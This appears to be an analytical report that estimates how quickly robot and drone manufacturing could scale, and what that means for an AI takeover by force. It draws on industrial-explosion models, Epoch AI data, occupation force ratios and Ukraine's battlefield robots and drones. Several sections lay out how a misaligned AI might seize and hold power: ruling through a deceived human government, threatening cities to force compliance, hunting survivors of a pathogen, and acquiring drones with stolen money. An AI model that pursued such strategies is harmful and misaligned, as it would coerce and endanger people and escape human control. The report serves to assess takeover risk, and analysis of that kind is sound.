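The factor of three looks too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses data on US manufacturing plants. A plant that does better than 90% of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants. Even if AI closed the whole 50% gap, the factor would be 1.5, and the product would be 6 instead of 12. Doubling the number of workers also won't double output unless the new workers have machines. Carl Shulman suggested a similar five- or tenfold gain in 2023, but he told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that his figure ignored the time needed to build those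 tools.

In the second stage, robots replace the people doing physical work. A set of factories, machines and robots could together build another set, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually double in number in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats can. The speed at the start of the second stage matters more for a takeover, because that is when an AI stops needing people.

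### How long the first doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar estimate this speed in two ways. One is to compare what factories cost with what they produce. US manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the sector would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then divide that time by two to four because AI would run the factories better, which gives a doubling time of six months to a year.

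The other way is to ask how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would work three times as many hours, and with a very good AI in control it might do twice as much in each hour. Its work would then be worth about $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets six months from a similar calculation, and adds that robots could multiply faster if investors put in money.

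Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short, because today's robot price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which owners normally spread over about ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the whole cost of a new factory counts toward that year's robots, so the factory cost per robot is about ten times as large. Building quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper design and management lower it to about one.

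The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both start from today's prices and assume AI can control machines as well as people control their bodies. In their main text, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling would take "on the order of a year", but in one line of the appendix they give a few years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

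Growth should then speed up as robots become cheaper to make. From data on other industries, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first one lasts a year. Nine doublings, or a 512-fold increase, would then take

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼) = 5.25 years

instead of nine. More than half of that time goes on the first eightfold increase, when robots are still scarce and people could most easily stop the process.

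### Converting car factories

Shulman thinks robot production could avoid most of the slow start by using existing factories. He told Patel that robot makers have tens of billions of dollars in revenue, while carmakers have over two trillion and build more than 60 million cars a year. The same mass of machinery as those cars would make about a billion human-sized robots a year. He cites the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, which happened without AI, as a precedent. He thinks unskilled people with a phone and a headset could supply the missing manual labor. He says that in less than a year the robots could do more physical work than all humans, and that their number could then double every few months.

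Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, writes the sum out. He takes 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, robots at 80 kg each, and a loss of half the capacity in the conversion:

90 million × 1,500 ÷ 80 × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

He thinks the world could reach that rate in perhaps under five years, or much later if the car factories proved unsuitable.

Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make, though. A humanoid has 20 to 40 high-precision reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Epoch AI estimates that the world now makes enough of the scarcest kinds for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. A billion robots a year would need about 2,000 times as many, and spare floor space in car plants would not supply them. Readers who commented on *How quickly could robots scale up?* also pointed out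 that robots have far more motors and joints per kilogram than cars do, and that a billion robots a year might use ten times the lithium the world now produces.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Todd that if people ran the conversion as they did in World War II, he guessed output might grow tenfold a year and reach a billion robots a year in five years. With superintelligence in charge, he thought it might take about one year. His estimate for human-run production is too optimistic. The fastest wartime growth that Epoch AI found was in American synthetic rubber, where output grew by a factor of 4.65 a year. At that rate, production of 10,000 robots a year would rise to about 22 million a year in five years. His estimate for superintelligence is much harder to check, because there are no examples of a superintelligence running a factory.

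易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports for the Chinese business site Huxiu that Tesla has begun to make its Optimus humanoid in the part of its Fremont plant that used to make the Model S and Model X. Tesla announced the end of those cars early in 2026 and the first production-quality robots in October, so the refit took less than a year. The line is designed to make a million robots a year, but Elon Musk said that it was at least another year from making 20,000 a week, which is about that rate. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier limits how fast it can be built. The hands are the hardest part to make. Musk also said that the robot's AI, reliability and lifespan still need work, and that other companies will not get Optimus robots until about the end of 2027.

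A carmaker can clear a hall and install a new line about as fast as Shulman's argument requires, but getting enough good parts for the line seems to take longer.

### Binder's tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) also looks at the suppliers. It draws on US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry uses. Binder uses them to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work, with 2017 production methods and no new technology.

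The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials that the industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and K the stock of buildings and equipment it needs. If the economy grows at a rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the largest growth rate, g. In a made-up example with a single industry, each dollar of annual output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment, and requires 80 cents' worth of machinery. If the remaining 50 cents all goes to new machinery, the stock of machinery grows by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 63% a year, and doubles in 1.1 years.

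Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and there would be no workers for extra factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* gives the results for plants that run day and night with breaks for maintenance. Each row of the table adds an obstacle to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
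| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a shift away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and installation | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output for people to consume | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The last row may not apply after a takeover, because an AI in full control could put nearly all its resources into growth once it no longer had workers to feed.

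In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robots are only 1.4% of output, while construction and machinery together are more than a third. Counting robot factories could therefore be a misleading way to judge how soon an AI could do without people, because steel, machine tools and power stations may take longer.

The yearly doubling also describes an economy that has already changed what it produces. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but too few machine tools to grow that fast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder calculates how quickly the economy could make that change while keeping living standards at their present level. On the fastest path, energy production doubles in about four years and again in roughly another two. If plants run day and night, there are about 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

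Binder thinks the later growth could be even faster, with a doubling every four to eight months, because American industry adopted its present methods when labor was expensive. A 1947 steel mill used many more workers and much less machinery for each ton of steel. If robot labor is nearly free, the 1947 method costs less. An automated economy could also leave out offices, canteens and drivers' cabs.

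At such speeds, construction delays cost much more. If capital could grow at a rate ρ without delays, and each new plant takes a time τ to start work, the actual rate is the g that satisfies

g = ρe^(−gτ).

A six-month construction delay cuts a growth rate of 0.8 a year to 0.59, which lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14. It cuts a growth rate of 2 a year to 1.13, which lengthens the doubling time from about 4 months to more than 7. Improving the machines therefore speeds up growth less and less unless AI can also shorten construction.

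### Objections to yearly doubling

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* doubted that production of the most advanced chips could double every year, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy would need, and that chipmakers could make up for long delays by expanding more. He also admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger sector. In his central case, one server with eight AI chips provides the computing for over a hundred AI workers, but the estimate behind that figure is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If AI workers needed far more computing than he assumes, chips would matter much more.

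The economists Jones and Tonetti have a more general model of this problem. Every task in it is essential, so the "weak links" keep total production finite even if output of some goods is unlimited. Binder answers that people could move to whatever task machines can't do. If that is one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people.

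That works for jobs most people can learn, such as fitting cables. It works less well for the chip engineers Timothy B. Lee has in mind, whose knowledge nobody has written down. A million former drivers couldn't replace them unless an AI could tell the drivers what to do, and an AI that could do that would already have the engineers' knowledge.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, says that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This seems right, because the tables show what machines could do if people let them and if AI could already do all the physical work. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it would prevent one everywhere, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that didn't.

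He also argues that when an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and so roughly four times the weapons. This should apply equally to an AI that has captured one country's industry and faces people in the others. But it doesn't apply at the beginning. If energy production takes four years to double, a country with a two-year head start would have less than twice its rival's output. It might be well ahead in robots and machine tools, but its rivals would still have time to notice and respond.

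### What people could build by themselves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study has a more modest scope. It assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and it mostly leaves out robots that build robots. Its estimates for 2025 are below.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
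| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Epoch AI then considers what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work and demand for them surged. It compares this with cases in which war suddenly increased demand. Before the Second World War reached its height, American fighter output was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year, and mobilization raised this to 2.8. For tanks, the factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47. The war in Ukraine has had a smaller effect, taking American and European shell production from no growth to a factor of 1.7 a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. With the same boost, production of quadruped robots would double every five to eight months, and production of drones, robotic arms and wheeled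 robots every 10 to 16 months.

The first delay is building new factories. This usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, though it can take as little as six. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant, about 40,000 people to build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

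Those numbers of workers are small. They exclude suppliers, but they suggest that a shortage of workers would not delay the first ten million robots. If so, robot workers and AI coaching would speed up production less at this stage than Shulman's account implies. AI would help mainly if it could shorten construction or find a way around scarce parts.

Reducers are the scarcest of these parts. Epoch AI expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and thinks a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Making reducers requires accuracy to within micrometers, which is far less demanding than chipmaking, and doesn't require clean rooms. But a robot with very dexterous hands might use three times as many reducers. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand.

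If the rush began at the end of 2027, Epoch AI thinks the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. It considers five to ten million plausible and thinks more than 15 million would take unusual luck. For drones, 100 to 200 million a year seems achievable, and 300 to 500 million seems ambitious but physically plausible. Drone makers can expand sooner because they don't depend on purpose-built factories. During the war in Ukraine, production of FPV drones began in small workshops and grew to over two million a year.

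### From 16,000 a year to a million a month

In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. The world already makes about 1.3 million drones and 2.75 million wheeled robots a month, so that figure is remarkable only if it counts general-purpose robots that could take over a factory worker's job. Of the types in Epoch AI's table, humanoids come closest to this description.

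To get from 16,000 humanoids a year to 12 million, output has to grow

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750-fold,

or about 9.6 doublings. At six months each, that takes 4.8 years. At nine months, the pace to which Epoch AI assumes growth will have slowed by the end of 2027, it takes 7.2 years. Counting from the middle of 2025, the world would reach a million a month in the spring of 2030 or the autumn of 2032.

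The newest counts fit the faster pace, although they differ a lot. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, 5.3 times as many as a year before (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one firm's count of 19,100, another's of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000. The head of a Chinese industry body put the country's shipments above 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026).

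IDC's growth rate implies a doubling about every five months. If 25,000 robots in half a year means 50,000 a year, that number has to double 7.9 times to reach a million a month. At six months per doubling, this again gives a date in the spring of 2030.

To meet the date in *AI 2027*, output would have to double every 4.4 months from 2025 to the end of 2028, or grow 6.6-fold a year. That isn't much faster than the growth in IDC's count, but it is faster than every wartime case on Epoch AI's list, and growth would have to continue at that rate long after the present supply of reducers ran out. Epoch AI also warns that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny base, and that today's research and marketing customers will eventually stop buying if the robots don't become useful.

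### Where the estimates part

Epoch AI's and Binder's projections are broadly comparable for the first few years, as Binder himself notes. Epoch AI projects that people could be making perhaps 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after demand takes off. Binder's model reaches a total of about 20 million robots roughly four years after full automation. The projections diverge later, once robots in Binder's model have built enough power stations and machine shops for everything to double each year.

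Shulman and Kokotajlo expect the early years to go much faster because they think very capable AI would remove the delays that human managers accept. Lee expects them to go much slower, and estimates that it will take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million robots or more. He assumes that factories and regulators will take about as long as they have with self-driving cars. Waymo already has cars that drive themselves, he says, but will still need years to replace most taxis.

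These differences matter more for robot workers than for weapons. Even with people in charge, the world could probably make over 100 million drones a year by 2030, so an AI with factories and obedient staff would not need to capture existing ones. It would have much more trouble getting machines that could repair a transformer or unload a truck. If robots are slow to build, the most dangerous existing machines an AI could capture are therefore general-purpose robots, along with the software that connects them.

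A good test of these forecasts would be how long a new reducer plant or robot factory takes to reach full output when AI does nearly all the planning and directs the crews. Humanoid shipments won't show who is right for some time, since nearly everyone expects them to grow quickly from such a small base. If Chinese builders still need six to nine months, and suppliers need as long again to catch up, the first ten million capable robots will probably take several years to build, and the machines that people have already deployed will matter throughout that period. If new plants reach full output within a few weeks, Kokotajlo's one-year estimate starts to look possible, and the machines that armies had before will hardly matter.

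## Holding ground and controlling populations with machines

Holding ground could take more robots than any of the other four military functions, and armies will probably automate it last. How much this raises the threshold for a takeover depends on whether an AI would have to occupy territory.

### Why infantry are hard to replace

Ground robots mostly move on wheels or tracks because these are simple and cheap. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that soldiers can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop such machines. A tracked robot can reach the door of an apartment block but will usually have trouble with the stairs. The operator also needs a constant link to the robot. Jamming can break a radio link, and a fibre-optic cable limits the robot's range and can snap. A self-driving robot would avoid this problem but would need expensive onboard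 computers.

Searching and detaining people is harder still. A search party moves furniture, opens cupboards and restrains people who struggle, preferably without killing them. This takes dexterous hands, which Timothy B. Lee thinks robots will lack for a long time. The searchers also have to tell fighters from civilians, who may wear the same clothes. AI may do part of this well, since language models can already be used to question people in most languages. But each innocent person a machine shoots by mistake gives others a reason to resist.

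An occupying force also has to stay, so someone must repair and resupply it where it is under attack. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) describes the best performance so far. According to Ukrainian officers, a single remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldiers present. It needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times. It also only had to keep people away, which is easier than policing a street, where a robot would have to let nearly everyone pass.

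According to an Atlantic Council article, robots can't replace infantry because soldiers still have to clear and hold urban areas when small Russian groups slip in. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, also thinks current technology can't replace people at scale.

Some Ukrainian commanders are more optimistic. Andrii Biletskyi, who leads the Third Army Corps, has argued that units using ground robots could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026 and eventually up to 80% fewer, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, predicted in 2024 that aerial drones and ground robots would eventually replace infantry altogether, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles*.

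Biletskyi's own corps has since seriously tested the idea. The corps says it regained 277 square kilometers by mid-October 2026 in Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive near the city of Lyman. Axe (2026), in *Armored assaults aren't dead*, reports that robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but that soldiers had to ride in and hold the ground. Delyurman (2026), in *Inside Operation Vivaldi*, describes drone footage of two infantrymen running through ruined apartment buildings and disappearing into a basement. The crew watching them needed four men to assemble, launch, navigate and fly one strike drone.

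### What Ukraine's ground robots have done

On 20 December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade announced the country's first robot-only assault. According to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*, the brigade's spokesman said that dozens of machines took part near the village of Lyptsi, including explosive FPV drones and ground robots with machine guns, but did not say when. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) relays the brigade's statement that the attack destroyed Russian positions, but destroying positions is easier than occupying them.

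The Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* reports that in July 2025 another unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade, said Russian troops had surrendered in an operation that used only drones and ground robots. This is some evidence that machines can take prisoners, though only when the soldiers have decided to cooperate.

Attacks have become larger since then, although the evidence for the largest comes from the Russian side. In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels described an assault near Lyman by 28 armed Ukrainian robots. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, 18 reportedly carried anti-tank weapons, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight were mobile bombs. The Russians claim to have repelled the assault.

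These robots are rarely used for combat. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat, according to Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. In EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026), a battalion commander says the 80% figure covers the whole Third Army Corps.

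National counts of supply and evacuation missions by ground robots have also grown quickly, from 7,511 in January 2026 to 31,398 in October, according to Defence Ministry figures in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). Monthly growth slowed from 26% in August to 10% in October. Units have a reason to report as many missions as they can, because each one earns points they can spend on equipment, but government specialists check the claims. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, explains that Russian FPV drones have made supply runs in ordinary vehicles nearly impossible close to the front.

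Robots carry supplies only over the last few miles of the supply chain, and people still load, steer and repair them. Trucks with human drivers bring the supplies to the points where the robots take over.

Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026). That is about 38,000 a year. President Zelensky had asked for at least 50,000, according to the Milwaukee Independent's *Ukraine races to field ground robots* (2026), and an official expected individual brigades' purchases to push the total past his target.

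Many of these robots don't last long. In late 2025 the head of Tencore, a Ukrainian robot maker, said that one brigade was losing two to five a day. If 30 brigades each lost robots at that rate, they would lose 22,000 to 55,000 a year, about as many as Ukraine is buying. Bidochko also describes the rescue of a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed the first six robots before they reached him, and the seventh brought him back.

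Russia's losses are less certain. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally is only 3,213 since 2022. Some of the robots hit may have survived, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on either number.

Nearly all the robots still have human operators. Bidochko cites the chief executive of Ark Robotics, who estimates that at most 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous, and says that each additional drone generally needs another operator. Recent tests suggest that robots may come to drive themselves. In November, Mukhina reported that a robot had covered almost 20 kilometers with nobody steering, though troops had mapped the route beforehand and the crew watched for mines and drones (*Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, 2026). In December, Katola reported a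 longer test with Tencore's system, which the company calls a world first (*AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, 2026).

The shortage of operators would matter much less to a misaligned AI than it does to Ukraine, because the AI could run a copy of itself for every robot. It would still need a communications link and a way to load and repair the robots, and people could attack both. Russia already jams the satellite frequencies that Ukraine's Starlink terminals use, and Reuters found that many of the drones and robots in Operation Vivaldi depended on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. If people kept control of the satellites, they could cut off many of the robots an AI had captured, at least until those robots could work without a link.

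### How many machines an occupation would take

Military planners often start from a ratio of 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, which comes from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995). James Quinlivan of RAND compared the number of soldiers and police in past operations with the size of the populations they were trying to control. He argued that the force needed depends more on the size of the population than on the number of guerrillas, since most of the force is busy protecting and controlling everyone else.

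The last column of this table applies some of his ratios to a world of 8.2 billion people.

| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 people | The same ratio worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| US police-style occupation of Germany after 1945 | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Indian campaign in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 47 million |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 54 million |
| British forces in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 164 million |
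| British forces in Northern Ireland | about 20 | 164 million |

At the highest ratio, a city of five million would take

5,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 100,000 soldiers, police or robots,

and the world would take 164 million. At 3 million humanoids a year, a rate that Epoch AI thinks people could reach by the end of 2030, building that many would take about 55 years. At 10 million a year it would take about 16.

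Even those times are too short if robots wear out. If each lasted five years, an output of 10 million a year could never sustain more than 50 million robots. But output might also grow. If it started at 10 million a year and doubled every year, factories would make 164 million robots in a little over four years. An AI that wanted to occupy the world with humanoids would therefore need robots that build robots, or would have to wait a long time.

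The evidence for this well-known ratio is limited. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and his 1995 article doesn't set a minimum of 20 per 1,000. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) nevertheless summarizes him as finding that success required at least that many, and says he later used the ratio to estimate that Iraq would need 500,000 foreign troops. The result also depends on who is counted. *Troop Levels in Stability Operations* (2007) puts the number of US troops then in Iraq at only about 60,000 if support troops are excluded. The whole force came close to 20 per 1,000 only if every support soldier and Iraqi policeman was counted.

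According to the Dupuy Institute, the number of troops per insurgent fits the history better. In its study of 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations, outcomes closely followed this ratio, and forces with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. By that standard, an AI would need about 82 million robots if one person in 1,000 took up arms against it, or 8.2 million if one in 10,000 did. Far more people might fight than in an ordinary insurgency if they knew an AI was ruling them.

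The number of troops needed also depends on strategy. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that protecting and coercing a population takes more troops than hunting the enemy. It also finds that a foreign force needs fewer troops if it tries to win people over than if it relies on coercion. An AI that offered people cheap medicine and food might therefore need a smaller army than one that relied only on threats.

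These studies don't show how many soldiers one robot could replace. A robot could stand guard for 20 hours a day, as long as two and a half soldiers on eight-hour shifts, which would cut the 164 million to about 66 million. Robots also wouldn't need leave. Quinlivan calculates that soldiers on six-month tours get two years between tours if an army keeps four at home for every one deployed. A robot army wouldn't need that reserve, but it would need spare parts and other robots to install them.

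A robot would be worth less than a soldier if it couldn't climb stairs, search a room or arrest somebody. If each robot did half a soldier's work, controlling the world's population would take 328 million of them. Robots might also get less help from the public. People sometimes tell a soldier they trust where a bomb is, but they may not tell a machine. An AI that read everyone's messages would need informers less, though.

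### Whether an AI would have to occupy anything

People use "takeover" to mean seizing one government, killing everyone, or controlling every population on Earth. The ability to hold ground is decisive only for the third. An AI seizing one government might need to hold only some buildings for a few days, and an AI that killed everyone would have nobody left to govern. Even an AI that wanted to rule everyone might avoid most of the work of holding ground.

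An AI could hold only the capital, as plotters do in coups that need just a few battalions. This works if officials elsewhere keep obeying whoever controls it. If they don't, the capital alone could take a large force to hold. Quinlivan lists Bogotá with five million people in about 1993, which would have required 100,000 troops at the Malayan ratio. He adds that such cities used to be safe bases for an intervening force but are now more likely to be the center of the disorder.

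An AI would save far more machines by ruling through obedient people. The United Nations deployed about 20,000 soldiers and police in Cambodia in the early 1990s, or 2.2 for every 1,000 inhabitants, and supervised about 60,000 local police. The UN force had little power to coerce anyone, so its success depended on Cambodians cooperating. An AI could get cooperation by hiding behind a human government, as in several of the takeover scenarios. If the police thought their orders came from a lawful president, the AI might need no robots on the streets.

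This arrangement is fragile because the police could change sides if people discover who is in charge. With good surveillance, the AI might be able to prevent this by watching the police closely and having organizers arrested early, but it would need somebody to make the arrests.

An AI could also watch people from the air and threaten to strike them. The best evidence of what this can achieve comes from Ukraine. According to RAND's article, each side can see and hit almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometers of the front, and ordinary vehicles have largely stopped driving there. But soldiers still live in basements and dugouts in that zone, and small groups get through on foot. Drones can therefore stop open movement and large gatherings but are much worse at finding a few people who hide.

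An AI might not have to find the people resisting it. If it needed a power station to keep running, it could threaten the surrounding city whenever output fell, without knowing who was responsible. Drones will be plentiful long before humanoid robots are, so an AI could make this threat much sooner than it could put a robot on every street. The threat would work better against an open strike than against quiet sabotage that looked like ordinary wear.

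An AI that killed people instead of governing them would not need police, though it might still need soldiers. If a pathogen left about 800,000 survivors, as in RAND's example, and the AI had to hunt them with ten robots for each, it would need 8 million robots. That is about a twentieth of what a worldwide occupation would take at 20 robots per 1,000 people. The ten-to-one ratio comes from wars in which the insurgents lived among other people, and survivors scattered across mountains and islands might be harder to find. But they would also find it hard to threaten the AI's power supply, so the AI could leave them alone for decades if its machines could keep the power on.

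## Ukraine's drone production and how autonomous the drones are

Robots can't yet hold much ground, but Ukraine has shown how quickly a country at war can build and use large numbers of cheap drones. Whether this makes an AI takeover by force more feasible depends on how much of the building, launching and flying people still do.

### Output, plans and capacity

Ukraine made about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. These are finished drones of every kind, from small FPV drones to long-range attack drones. Wall (2026) reports in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* that the Defence Ministry planned to make more than 7 million in 2026.

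The last column below shows the doubling time of output in months, calculated as 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln r, where r is the factor by which output grows in a year.

| Year | Drones | What the number counts | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.8 million | Output | – | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | Output | 2.75 | 8 months |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | Output | 1.8 | 14 months |
| 2026 | over 7 million | Ministry's plan | 1.75 | 15 months |
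| 2026 | 10 million | President Zelensky's figure | 2.5 | 9 months |

Ukraine's drone output grew fivefold from 2023 to 2025, doubling about every ten months. Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 10 to 16 months for drone production in a wartime rush.

Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones is harder to interpret. In June 2026 he said Ukraine would make that many by the end of the year (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). By July he was saying that Ukraine produces 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). But TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* describes the 10 million as manufacturing capacity.

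The 10 million figure is probably either capacity or a hopeful forecast, because Ukraine's capacity has been well above its output before. In June 2025 Zelensky said that Ukraine could make about eight million uncrewed systems a year but lacked the money to do so (Rozouvan, *Ukraine can manufacture eight million unmanned systems annually, says Zelensky*). Known output that year was about half that.

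The newest figures, from October, cover purchases by the defense ministry's procurement agency. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and ordered 5.5 times as many. The rise in deliveries is therefore about 270%, not the headline's 370%, and it covers only one buyer. The agency is probably buying a larger share of the total, because if all production had grown that much, Ukraine would be making about 15 million drones a year, more than even Zelensky says. In 2024 the government contracted for only 1.6 million drones, according to *Game of drones*, an analysis from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, and volunteers paid for many of the others.

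Those contracts cost 114 billion hryvnias, or about $1,700 per drone at the exchange rate OSW uses. At that price, a million drones would cost $1.7 billion, which a misaligned AI might well be able to earn or steal. Finding a seller would be harder, because the Ukrainian army wants every drone it can get and exports require official permission.

### How an FPV strike works

Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones now account for over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Nearly all of Ukraine's striking power is therefore uncrewed, but people still perform most of the tasks in each attack.

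CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the best account of how Ukrainian crews fly first-person-view (FPV) drones. It draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, and its figures are mostly from 2024. A reconnaissance drone usually finds the target first. The crew then prepares the FPV drone, and the pilot flies it towards the target by hand. A consumer drone hovers by itself when the pilot lets go of the sticks, but an FPV drone needs constant control of its pitch, roll, yaw and throttle. The video may also arrive two or three seconds late, and in that time a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 meters.

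A drone's radio link is hardest to maintain in the last stretch of its flight to the target. Many valuable targets carry a jammer that blocks radio signals within 200 to 300 meters. Even without a jammer, a hill or building can cut the link as the drone descends.

With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used terminal guidance systems, the pilot enters a PIN before the mission and flies the drone to the area. If jamming starts, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot has found the target and locked on, the software flies the drone the rest of the way, though the pilot can adjust the aim slightly if the link still works.

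The software steers the drone in place of the pilot for the last few hundred meters, or for a kilometer or more with better systems, but the rest of the crew's work stays the same. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with such features in half an hour to a day. An AI looking for human accomplices would therefore have less need for skilled pilots.

### What guidance does to the hit rate

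CSIS puts the success rate at 10 to 20% for manual flight and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. Taking the middle of each range, a hit would need on average

1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7 drones by hand, or 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3 with guidance.

For a crew of four, that is 27 person-flights per hit without guidance and 5 with it. Guidance can therefore cut labor per hit by about four-fifths without removing anyone from the crew.

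These rates may overstate the benefit of guidance. Some of CSIS's sources sell the systems, and operators it interviewed put the rate for skilled pilots at 30 to 50%, so guidance helps experts much less than beginners. Guided drones also usually hit a tank but may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it. OSW estimates that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets.

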